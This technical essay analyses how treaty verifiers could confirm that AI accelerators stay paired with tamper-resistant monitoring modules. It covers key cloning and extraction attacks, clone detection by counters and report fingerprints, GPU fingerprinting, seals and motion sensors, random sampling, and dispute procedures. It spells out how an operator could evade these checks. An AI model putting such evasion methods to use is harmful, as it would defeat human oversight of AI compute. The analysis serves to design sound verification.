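Estonia's identity cards contain private keys that let people use public services online, sign legal documents and vote. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) found that the manufacturer had sometimes broken the security rules by generating these keys outside the card's chip. In several cases it had loaded the same key into different people's cards, so the cardholders could impersonate each other. Investigators eventually counted 74,581 cards with keys from outside the chip, according to the Estonian newspaper Postimees. It took them nearly 18 months to confirm the problem, and nobody had reported any misuse.

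Parsovs found the flaws by studying the cards' public certificates. A verifier could similarly search the treaty's register for public keys that appear twice. This would catch a careless manufacturer, but not a dishonest one that registered a key once and secretly gave a copy to its own government.

A thief can also attack the issuer. In 2011, intruders broke into RSA, which makes SecurID login tokens. RSA did not reveal what they took, but it replaced millions of tokens. *Drifting Keys* (Bowers, Juels and colleagues, 2013) reports speculation that the intruders had obtained information about the tokens' keys, and that the breach later led to an attempt to use cloned tokens against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

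When rival states inspect each other, the module manufacturer may answer to one of the governments under inspection. That government could then get the modules' private keys without breaking into any modules. The keys for 10,000 modules could fit in a file small enough to email. A duplicate at the declared site would respond promptly, from the right place and with a valid certificate. Inspectors would find no damaged or missing modules, because nobody would have opened any.

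### Generating keys in front of witnesses

The parties can reduce this risk by having each module generate its identity key during the pairing visit. The private key then never leaves the module, and the witnesses record only the public key. However, the witnesses cannot see whether the module generated the key from a new random number. It might be using a key the manufacturer loaded in advance, or a number the manufacturer can predict.

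Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2018), in *True2F*, addressed this problem for security keys, the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites. In their design, the user's browser contributes to the device's key and checks that the device has used the contribution, but never learns the private key. For a treaty module, the verifier's equipment could take the browser's place. A simplified version would work like this:

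1. The module chooses a secret number *x* and sends the public value *X* = *xG*. Here *G* is a public constant, and nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *X*.
2. The verifier's equipment chooses its own secret number *y* and sends it to the module over a cable that nobody else can tap.
3. The module uses *x* + *y* as its private key.
4. The equipment calculates *X* + *yG* and confirms that it matches the module's new public key.

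A manufacturer that knows *x* still lacks *y*, and the verifier knows *y* but not *x*. The module cannot choose *x* to cancel out *y*, because it has to send *X* first. The operator could contribute a third number in the same way, and has good reason to, since anyone with a copy of the key could forge reports that incriminate the operator.

A rigged module could still leak the finished key by hiding a few bits of it in each signature. In True2F, the device and browser prevent this by producing each signature together, which lengthens a login from 23 to 57 milliseconds. Under a treaty, the device that takes the browser's place would have to belong to the verifier and sit beside the module, so that signatures pass through it before reaching any equipment the operator controls. Dauterman and colleagues do not cover other ways of leaking a key, such as slightly varying the timing of answers.

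A device that generates its own keys can still be cloned if it generates them badly. In 2017, researchers found that they could probably calculate an Estonian identity card's private key from its public key with fairly modest computing power. Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones* attributed this to a fault in how the chip generated the key pair. Witnesses watching the chip generate its keys would not have noticed the fault. The problem extended beyond Estonia. According to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, Spanish police deactivated the certificates of identity cards produced since April 2015, and a Spanish news site predicted that the flaw could affect more than 17 million cards.

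If modules shipped with no key at all, the operator could put an ordinary small computer in a module's case, let it generate a key in front of the witnesses, and read the key afterwards. Each module therefore needs a factory key to show that it is genuine hardware, as well as the witnessed key for its identity. Since the manufacturer may have copied the factory keys, the witnesses should also pick modules at random from sealed stock and take some of them apart. Petrie and Aarne expect that parts added to accelerators after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security, and Petrie thinks outsiders would have to investigate key loading, among other steps, in detail.

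### Stealing a key from a finished module

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, one of a widely used family of security keys. The attack took a few minutes with the device and about 24 hours of computer processing afterwards, which Roche expected further engineering to cut to less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better measuring instrument that he thought was probably unnecessary. He had to open the device's plastic case but not the chip's packaging. The research behind the attack took two years.

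The flaw was in a cryptographic library from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. NinjaLab, Roche's company, says that every Infineon security chip that uses the library is vulnerable, including TPMs. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels, so a certificate is weak evidence that a state with a good laboratory cannot extract a module's key. Infineon has since written a patch, and newer YubiKeys use a different library. A treaty needs a plan for updating or replacing every module if someone finds a similar flaw.

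Other published attempts took longer or failed. In 2021, NinjaLab extracted a key from Google's Titan security key after about ten hours with the device and six hours of processing. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat Roche's attack in two weeks. The team captured the signal with homemade equipment but ran out of time before recovering any keys. A state could continue for much longer. The TEE.fail attack on server processors needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

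If each module has its own key, an operator who wants to falsify reports for 1,000 accelerators has to attack 1,000 modules. The protection this provides depends on how long each module takes to attack. The table assumes that treaty modules would be as hard to attack as these security keys, and that "a few minutes" means five minutes.

| To copy 1,000 modules | If each is like the Titan key | If each is like the YubiKey |
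|---|---|---|
| Time with the modules, using one set of equipment | 10,000 hours, or 417 days | 83 hours |
| Time with the modules, using ten sets | 42 days | About 8 hours |
| Processing, using 100 computers | 2.5 days | 10 days |

Ten sets of Roche's cheaper equipment would cost about €100,000, while 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. Unique keys are essential, but they don't make cloning unaffordable once an operator has found a flaw like this one. Their main benefit is that the operator has to open 1,000 cases without leaving a broken seal or an unexplained gap in the reports.

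A designer can also reduce the number of devices that contain secrets. An accelerator that only has to check its module's approvals can store just a public key, as in Petrie's main off-switch design, so a thief who opens it finds nothing useful. The module still needs a private key to sign the approvals.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. A chip can recreate its key each time it starts, so a thief who opens the chip while the power is off finds no stored key. Petrie mentions PUFs as one possible source of secrets for his circuits. The mesh enclosure described earlier works on the same principle.

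"Unclonable" refers to the PUF's physical structure. Even if nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same irregularities, an operator only needs a device that gives the same responses. If the PUF produces a single key, the module must use that key to sign every report. An attack that extracts keys during signing, as Roche's did, could therefore still work, and any ordinary chip loaded with the stolen key would pass as the original.

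Some PUFs instead give a different answer to each of many challenges. An operator might collect enough answers to predict the others, or get a list of answers from whoever tested the chip in the factory. Before relying on such a PUF, a designer should have an independent team try to predict new answers from recorded ones. The witnesses should also control the factory test, because otherwise the manufacturer could keep a copy of the list.

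### One identity in two places

If module 17 appears to answer from two distant sites, the operator may have a clone, or may be relaying both challenges to one genuine module. Timing can distinguish these cases. Suppose the sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, and a trusted server beside each one sends module 17 a different nonce at the same moment. A single module would be at least 500 kilometres from one of the servers, and a round trip over that distance takes at least 3.3 milliseconds at the speed of light. If both servers receive correct answers within 3 milliseconds, there must be two copies of the key.

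An operator could easily evade this test within its own country by never letting the second copy answer. The test is more useful against a manufacturer that sells modules in several countries and gives some of them the same identity. The treaty's parties would have to compare their registers to find such duplicates.

### When two copies diverge

An operator is more likely to let the clone and the original take turns. Suppose accelerator 17 trains a forbidden model on some days. On those days, the clone reports that the accelerator is idle, and the original reports on other days and whenever inspectors visit.

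One defence is to number the module's reports with a rising counter, like the one proposed for approvals. Say the operator copies module 17 just after report 100:

| Challenge | Which copy answers | Number in the answer | Highest number the verifier has seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clone | 101 | 100 | Accepted |
| Second | Clone | 102 | 101 | Accepted |
| Third | Original | 101 | 102 | Rejected, because the number has not risen |

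The verifier notices nothing while the clone is answering. The divergence appears when the original returns, but the operator can easily prevent it by also sending the first two challenges to the original and discarding its answers. The original then also reaches 102, and the verifier accepts its next report as number 103. Requiring the verifier to sign its challenges wouldn't help, because the operator can give both copies the same one.

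Security keys for websites already use such counters. ImperialViolet's blog post *Signature counters* (2023) explains that the counters fail if the attacker knows exactly when the owner has used the original. A thief with a stolen login key would rarely know this, but a data centre operator controls both copies and knows whenever either one answers.

**Keys that change at random** are harder to keep in step. Bowers and colleagues propose a device with an extra key that it keeps changing, one small piece at a time, using random numbers generated inside the device. A clone starts with the same extra key but cannot predict the later changes. If both copies go on reporting, the chance of detecting the clone is

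`1 − c^(−n)`

where *c* is the number of possible values for each piece and *n* is the number of pieces that have changed between the theft and the next report from either copy. With one new bit an hour and a first report ten hours after the theft, the chance is 99.9 percent. If the clone reports before anything has changed, *n* is zero and that report passes unnoticed.

Bowers and colleagues designed the method for login tokens that display only eight digits. In their data from nearly 56,000 tokens, the average token was used three times a week. A treaty module that reports hourly would send 168 reports a week and could add a new 128-bit number to each, so a single missed change would almost certainly expose a clone.

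However, the operator can defeat this too if it still has the original. It sends each challenge to the original first, reads the new random number in the answer, and puts the same number into the clone's false report. The original and the verifier then have the same history of random numbers but different readings.

**A fingerprint of past messages** can close this gap. Milner, Cremers and colleagues show in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* that an attacker can bring two counters back into agreement after using a stolen key. They propose putting a fingerprint of all earlier nonces in each message, which nobody can reset to an earlier state. A treaty module should include its full reports in the fingerprint, so that the operator can't copy the nonces and change the readings.

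With this change, the clone's first false report makes the two histories differ permanently. The original's fingerprint covers a report that accelerator 17 was busy, while the verifier's covers a report that it was idle. The original's next report will therefore fail the check, even if the original has received every challenge.

| What each report contains | If the operator doesn't synchronise the copies | If the operator forwards every challenge and copies the original's numbers |
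|---|---|---|
| A rising counter | The original's next report fails | No divergence |
| A new random number | The original's next report almost certainly fails | No divergence |
| A fingerprint of all earlier reports | The original's next report fails | The original's next report still fails |

The operator's remaining option is to use the clone for every report from then on. Milner and colleagues point out that if an impostor behaves exactly as expected and the original never acts again, nobody else can tell them apart. An inspector can still find the clone by reading the original's fingerprint during a visit and comparing it with the one the verifier holds. To pass this check, the operator would have to rewrite the original's memory or put the clone in a convincing copy of the original's case. The module's memory should therefore be as hard to alter as its key is to read.

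Lost messages require more care with fingerprints than with counters, because each fingerprint depends on the previous report. The module should store each report before sending it and keep it until the verifier confirms receipt. Otherwise, a power failure could make an honest module look like a clone. The verifier should also require the module to supply any missing reports.

Detection is useful only if the verifier acts on it. WebAuthn, the standard that websites use for security keys, treats a counter that fails to rise as a sign of a possible clone, but leaves the response to each website (quoted in Firstyear, 2021). ImperialViolet reports that the few sites known to check the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and that no counter was known to have caught an attack. Rejecting the answer alone achieves little, because the attacker can raise the counter and try again. A treaty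 should therefore require the parties to suspend the module and examine it.

### Identifying the GPU without a key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising an accelerator by its physical differences from others of the same model, so there would be no stored key to steal. The fingerprint could also help with pairing if an accelerator has no usable secret.

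Some GPU fingerprints are too general to detect clones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in calculations, which reveal a GPU's model but are the same for every GPU of that model. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) distinguished GPUs with identical hardware and software, using a method they developed to identify web users' devices and detect devices that imitate them.

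In Tee and Happel's method, many parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records this order as the fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads (small parallel tasks) take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, someone records its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier later sends one of these seeds as a nonce, choosing one it has not used before, and compares the chip's answer with the record.

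Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two to test identification. They matched each test fingerprint to the most similar one on record for the same seed.

| Test | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
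|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| The better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for a first test, but 24 GPUs are very few compared with a site of 10,000. Even with two runs, the confidence interval allows an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 150 wrong results each time the verifier checked the site. Distinguishing 10,000 GPUs may also be harder than distinguishing 24. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers to require more fingerprints, both for the original record and for each check.

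Preparing the record for five years of hourly checks could require almost 12 days of testing on each accelerator before it enters service. The checks would use 43,800 seeds, and each seed would need eight runs of 2.9 seconds. Daily checks would reduce the testing time to about 12 hours.

The record also needs protection, because anyone who has it can answer the challenges without the chip. If the manufacturer runs the tests, it could give its government a copy of the record, just as it could with a key.

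### How far a slow fingerprint can travel

Tee and Happel want to use the fingerprint to check location, with distant servers timing the GPU's answers. They warn that an operator could hide a longer journey within any variation in the running time, but they do not report how much the time varied. If it varied by 1 percent, the slack would be

`0.01 × 2.9 seconds = 29 milliseconds`

Saving 29 milliseconds would hide about 2,900 kilometres of distance, at 100 kilometres for each millisecond of round-trip time. An operator could save the same amount of time by running the GPU 1 percent faster than the verifier expected. To limit the hidden distance to 100 kilometres, the verifier would need to predict the running time to within 1 millisecond, or about one part in 2,900.

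Adding a separate, faster timing test would not solve this, because a different device could answer it, as could have happened in the B200 location test. The fingerprint would be more useful during an inspection. An inspector could disconnect the server from every network and run the fingerprint test over a direct connection to check, without opening the server, whether the registered GPU was still there.

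Tee and Happel also have yet to test whether GPU fingerprints remain stable at different temperatures, after transport and power cuts, and over years of use. If the fingerprints change, it may be possible to correct for this or to record them under a range of conditions.

The most serious open question is whether an operator could simulate a GPU well enough to produce its fingerprint in time. Such a simulation would be a clone made without a stolen key. Tee and Happel recommend repeated attempts to break the method and say that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would help greatly. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some secret, so that an operator who can imitate the known ones could still face a new one. But someone would have to record each GPU's answers to the secret functions before the operator received it, so this would not work for GPUs the operator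 already has.

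## Inspecting for moved modules and resolving failed checks

If an accelerator has no usable secret, electronic checks may not detect that the operator has moved its module to an idle accelerator in the next rack. An inspector who opens both racks and compares the serial numbers with the register will see the mismatch immediately.

Inspectors can't watch 10,000 accelerators all the time, so a treaty would combine occasional visits with equipment that shows what has happened between them.

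| Measure | What it detects | Main practical problem | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure around module and accelerator | Someone opening it to separate them | Cooling and repairs | A skilled attacker gets in without leaving a trace |
| Seal on a case, slot or connector | Someone opening or unplugging it | Every repair breaks a seal | The operator copies the seal, or removes and refits it |
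| Camera | People moving hardware between visits | Footage may reveal secrets | Blind spots, power cuts or false footage |
| Motion sensor in the module | Someone moving the module | Vibration and legitimate repairs | The operator moves the cable or the accelerator instead |
| Random visit | Missing modules, wrong serial numbers, added switches | Inspectors' time and access | The operator has warning or influences the choice of racks |

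### Enclosures, seals and cameras

Putting each module and its accelerator in one tamper-evident enclosure would make it hard to separate them unnoticed. Cooling the enclosed chip is difficult, because a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne consider running the enclosure's wall between the chip and its cooler, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or around both, where it would have to let the heat out. For air cooling, they suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside, with radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer heat out through the wall.

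Engineers could probably design an enclosure for a whole tray or rack more quickly, because it can follow standard dimensions. But one break-in would then expose every accelerator inside, and the rack would have to keep working when some of them failed. Petrie and Aarne expect Nvidia's NVL72 to handle such failures more easily than Google's TPUs, which are linked in grids where one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

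Also, an enclosure can show only that nobody has changed its contents since it was sealed. If the operator had already hidden a switch inside, the enclosure would keep the switch from being found.

More simply, an inspector could seal the server's lid and the module's slot and cables. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. An operator who had to move 1,000 modules would still struggle to hide the moves, but one who needed only ten accelerators to run a forbidden model might succeed. Repairs make the inspector's job harder, because an operator who makes ten a week has a good reason to break at least ten seals a week, and the inspector has to tell these from seals broken for other reasons.

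Data centres usually have cameras, but the operator controls them and could supply old or altered footage. The verifier would need sealed cameras of its own, but these might film things the operator wants to keep secret. One compromise would be to store the footage on site and have each camera send the verifier only a cryptographic fingerprint of every hour's recording. In a dispute, the operator would have to produce footage that matched the fingerprint.

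### What to watch and what to sample

Cankaya lists what a verifier should watch continuously, what it can inspect at random and what it should never trust. The list is for a system that taps network cables, but most of it also applies to modules.

| Treatment | Cankaya's list | What it would mean for modules |
|---|---|---|
| Watch continuously | People entering and leaving, and the devices they handle; the cabling of the verifier's equipment; the outer perimeter; suspicious radio or sound from the servers | Record everyone who touches a module or its cables |
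| Inspect at random | Seals; sensors and other analog parts; who really made each device | Open some racks and compare modules, accelerators and seals with the register |
| Never trust, even after inspection | Chips that the side relying on them did not make at home; software that it neither wrote at home nor can formally verify | Do not assume that a foreign-made module reports truthfully because it passed an inspection |

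The last row conflicts with Baker and colleagues' proposal for an open design that both sides can check and trust. Cankaya is more doubtful, partly because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its layout, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to detect this. If Cankaya is right, an inspection can establish where module 17 is and perhaps whether anyone has opened it, but not whether its manufacturer sabotaged it. Each side might then want its own module on every accelerator, which would double the number to inspect.

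Cankaya also doubts that seals alone can stop a capable state, and assumes that cameras, sensors or even guards will protect the equipment for as long as it is in use. The operator also needs protection from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors continuously.

### The buddy tag

Nuclear inspectors have faced a problem much like module swapping. Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 mobile missiles and requires a tag for each, but the country secretly has 110. If it can carry tags from base to base ahead of the inspectors, every base they visit will have enough tags for its missiles.

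Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a solution called the buddy tag. Each country gets one tag for every missile it may own. The tag stays near the missile but isn't attached to it, which avoids any worry that it might interfere with the weapon. Jordan (1991), in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, describes how an inspection would work:

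1. The inspecting country names a site at short notice.
2. The host stops moving missiles and tags there. Satellites or monitors at the gates check that no missiles leave.
3. A motion sensor in each tag detects any movement from then on.
4. The inspectors count the missiles and the tags. They also check that each tag is genuine and that nobody has opened or moved it.

A missile without a tag is evidence of a violation, even if the inspectors don't know how many missiles the country has elsewhere.

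The sensor has to detect a very slow, careful movement without being triggered by passing lorries. Sandia built only this part of the tag, and in laboratory tests it detected accelerations as small as 10 millionths of gravity. Jordan found that such a movement stood out clearly from the vibration of a 27-tonne lorry crossing a speed bump 1.2 metres away, and from that of a locomotive passing 3.7 metres away at 72 kilometres an hour. Recordings of magnitude 5 earthquakes about 140 kilometres away produced much weaker signals.

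*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes a newer prototype tag for counting warheads. It was meant to report movements of more than 1 metre and ignore those under 75 centimetres, limits the team called somewhat arbitrary. A green light meant that the tag had stayed still for the required time, such as 24 or 48 hours, and a red light meant that it had moved. The motion sensor cost several thousand dollars, and the team said the prototype needed more testing.

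By 2020, Alexander Glaser and Moritz Kütt had a version with five accelerometers that cost about $200. Their paper, *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, says they used open-source software and an accelerometer free of export controls, which would make it easier for rival states to build and test the same device. They put the tag beside a commuter railway because two train cars weigh about as much as a missile launcher. Passing trains caused no false alarms. Princeton University's *Princeton's small commuter line* (2020) quotes Glaser as saying the tag could also detect a very gentle push while a heavy vehicle went by. The evidence for this is weaker, because slides by Glaser (2020), in *Warhead Monitoring & Verification*, show that the train's vibration was real but the push was synthetic data representing an acceleration of 20 millionths of gravity.

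### Catching modules that move between racks

A treaty module could contain a similar motion sensor. Unlike the buddy tag in DeLand and colleagues' design, which had no remote communications, the module already has a network connection, so the verifier could check all 10,000 modules at once to see whether any had moved.

In the earlier example, an operator diverted 1,000 accelerators and moved their modules to others doing permitted work. If the verifier announces a visit two days ahead, ten technicians can put every module back in a little over eight hours. Motion sensors would prevent this:

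1. When the verifier announces the visit, it sends every module a signed order to start recording movement.
2. If the operator leaves the misplaced modules alone, inspectors will find some accelerators without a module and others with two. If it moves them back, their next signed reports will show the movement.
3. The inspectors visit a random sample of accelerators, compare the serial numbers with the register and trace the cables.

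The modules could also record movement all year, and the verifier could check each movement against the repair log. Each module would need a small battery to keep recording while unplugged.

Distances in a data centre are much shorter than those between missile bases. Racks are about 0.6 metres wide, so a sensor that ignored movements under 75 centimetres would miss a swap between neighbouring racks. A treaty module should react to a move of a few centimetres, which is enough to reach the next server in the same rack.

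Jordan's sensor may suit this better, because it detects acceleration and doesn't try to measure distance. An operator could try to move a module so smoothly that the sensor missed it. Speeding up for half the distance and slowing down for the other half takes

`time = 2 × √(distance / acceleration)`

At an acceleration of 10 millionths of gravity, a module would need about two and a half minutes to move 0.6 metres. That is fast enough to be useful to an attacker, but any jolt would reveal the move, and it is hard to pull a module out of its slot that gently. Jordan thought even a state could not move a module this smoothly.

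No one appears to have published a test of a buddy tag inside a working data centre. Jordan's system filters out vibrations faster than about one cycle a second, which should remove most of the vibration from server fans. A technician working on the next server might still set it off.

The sensor cannot detect an electronic switch that connects one stationary module to several accelerators. The operator could also move the cables or swap the accelerators without moving the modules, so the accelerators would need seals or motion sensors too.

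Critics of the buddy tag have pointed out that a country could leave a dummy weapon beside the tag and hide the real one. In a data centre, the dummy could be a broken accelerator with the right label, which inspectors could expose by running a workload on it. Tags also can't reveal secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that nuclear treaties use satellites and other national surveillance to find them.

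### How many accelerators to check

If a fraction *p* of the accelerators lack their own module and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1 percent of the accelerators lack a module, 299 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these accelerators. Cankaya uses the same formula for auditing recorded computations.

| Accelerators without their own module, out of 10,000 | Share | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
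|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of modules that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 299 checks would also be enough for a million accelerators. The formula allows inspectors to pick the same accelerator twice. If they avoid repeats at a site with 10,000 accelerators, they need 294 checks to find at least one of 100 missing modules and about 2,600 to find at least one of ten.

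At ten minutes each, 299 checks would take one team 50 hours. The verifier could instead check 100 accelerators a month. If the same share of modules stayed missing, each monthly visit would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one missing module, and three visits together would have a 95 percent chance.

All this assumes that a check always finds a missing module. If inspectors overlooked half of the missing modules, perhaps because the operator had fitted convincing dummies, they would need 598 checks instead of 299.

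### How warning and restrictions weaken a random sample

The calculation also fails if the operator can influence which accelerators the inspectors see, or can prepare those accelerators before the inspectors see them. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accelerators lack a module, the modules have no motion sensors, and a technician can move a module in five minutes.

| What the operator can do | Chance that 299 checks find a missing module |
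|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Use half an hour's warning, with ten technicians | 70% |
| Refuse access to any five of the chosen accelerators | 8% |
| See the list of chosen accelerators 15 minutes before the checks | Close to zero |
| Declare 1 percent of the accelerators off limits | Zero |

Ten technicians can supply 60 of the 100 accelerators with modules in half an hour, and all 100 in an hour, using modules borrowed from elsewhere or brought out of hiding.

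Seeing the list of chosen accelerators in advance is even more useful to the operator. On average, only three of the 299 will lack a module, and one technician can fix all three in 15 minutes by taking modules from accelerators that aren't on the list. Inspectors should therefore reveal each choice only when they are ready to check it. Letting the operator refuse five checks is nearly as damaging, because a sample of 299 rarely contains more than five accelerators without modules.

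An operator may have good reasons to restrict access, such as protecting a customer's secret work. The treaty could let the operator cover screens or stop a job before the check, while an inspector watches the rack, but it shouldn't let the operator refuse the check altogether.

Choosing whole racks would save time but greatly weaken the sample. With 72 accelerators in each rack, the site would have 139 racks, and the operator could put all 100 unmonitored accelerators in two of them. Inspectors who opened four random racks would check 288 accelerators, almost as many as before, but would have only a 6 percent chance of choosing at least one of those two. Checking 299 individually chosen accelerators would typically require opening more than 120 racks.

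### Twenty-four false alarms a day

Honest modules will sometimes fail a check because of heat, a loose cable or a network fault. If one challenge in 10,000 fails for such a reason, hourly challenges to 10,000 accelerators will produce

`10,000 × 24 / 10,000 = 24`

false alarms a day. Inspectors could not investigate each one in person, and after a few weeks nobody would take them seriously.

Repeating the test removes most false alarms. If failures were independent, an honest accelerator somewhere on the site would fail twice in a row only about once every 417 days. But some faults, such as a loose cable, persist. If one fault in ten lasted long enough to cause a second failure, 2.4 alarms a day would remain.

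If an accelerator fails a simultaneous challenge, the verifier should retest every module at once. If two accelerators share a module, retesting only the accelerator that failed lets the module pass, because it no longer has to respond for the other one.

It should also record failures that disappear on the second test. An accelerator that has not been tampered with would average about 0.07 false alarms in 30 days. Among the 10,000 accelerators, one would have four or more in that time by chance only about once in eight years. Four failures in a month would therefore justify an inspection. An operator who borrowed a module for an hour each day, and therefore missed one challenge a day, would reach that limit on the fourth day.

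Cankaya calls the wider difficulty the attribution problem, because a failed check doesn't show what caused it. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if the operator can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system before it goes into use and find the typical causes of false alarms.

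A dishonest verifier could also rig a module to fail on purpose, giving its inspectors an excuse to open a particular rack. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault could leak one bit of secret information, and suggests agreeing on a fault rate above which faults become suspicious.

### From a failed check to a cancelled key

According to Cankaya, disputes should go through agreed stages of increasing disclosure and investigation, and end with a finding of either technical error or malice. The working paper leaves open what an investigation would involve. Baker and colleagues suggest several steps for ambiguous findings, including requests for clarification and focused investigations. For modules, the sequence could be:

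1. **Retest.** Within a minute, the verifier challenges all the modules again with new nonces. If module 17 passes, the verifier records the first failure and takes no further action unless it was the fourth in a month.
2. **Isolation.** Otherwise, the operator disconnects accelerator 17 from the other accelerators. It leaves the accelerator, the module and the cables in place and keeps the camera footage.
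3. **Explanation.** The operator has a day to supply its logs and suggest a cause. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle simple cases, as Baker and colleagues note that arms control studies have recommended.
4. **Inspection.** At the next weekly repair visit, or sooner if several modules fail together, inspectors check the seals, serial numbers, cables and movement records. They also check a random sample of accelerators in nearby racks.
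5. **Decision.** If a part is faulty, the two sides replace it and pair the devices again. If they find tampering, the verifier permanently cancels the module's key and stops relying on any report it has sent since its last successful inspection.

With 2.4 lasting failures a day and weekly visits, about eight accelerators would be idle at any time, or less than 0.1 percent of the site.

Some failed checks will have no clear explanation. A stray cosmic ray can change a stored bit and leave no trace, so requiring a finding of error or malice every time may be unrealistic. The two sides could instead replace both devices, examine the old ones together and count the case towards a yearly limit on unexplained failures. They could base the limit on tests at a jointly run site. An operator who exceeded the limit would face more inspections, whether the cause was cheating or poor maintenance.

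Baker and colleagues list further options if the evidence of cheating grows, including more intrusive checks and shutting down some or all of the operator's clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator can't build up a serious violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

For enabling modules, the treaty could let the verifier suspend up to 100 of the 10,000 on its own and require both sides' consent to suspend more. This limit would be enough for ordinary failures without letting a rival shut down the site, but a flaw in every module would still need an emergency procedure.

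### Keeping track of spares and repairs

An operator could hide undeclared work on accelerators that it reports as isolated or broken, because these aren't expected to answer challenges. The register should therefore list every accelerator as in use, isolated, spare or removed, and the four totals should add up to the number the maker delivered. If a site has received 10,300 accelerators and has 10,000 in use, eight isolated and 200 spare, the operator must account for the 92 it has removed. The register should track modules in the same way.

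The repair rules described earlier already keep spare modules sealed and stop the operator from keeping removed parts. Spare accelerators should stay sealed too, and two more rules would make the accounts harder to falsify:

- When the verifier announces an inspection, repairs stop. Parts on the workbench or in transit stay separate until an inspector has seen them, an option that DeLand and colleagues suggest for warheads on the move.
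- The operator cannot keep more than an agreed number of accelerators in isolation, and it has to cut their power in view of a camera.

Inspectors must also be able to choose spare, isolated and removed accelerators for their random checks. If they could choose only from accelerators listed as in use, an operator could list 100 working ones as spares and run them unmonitored, and no number of checks would find them.
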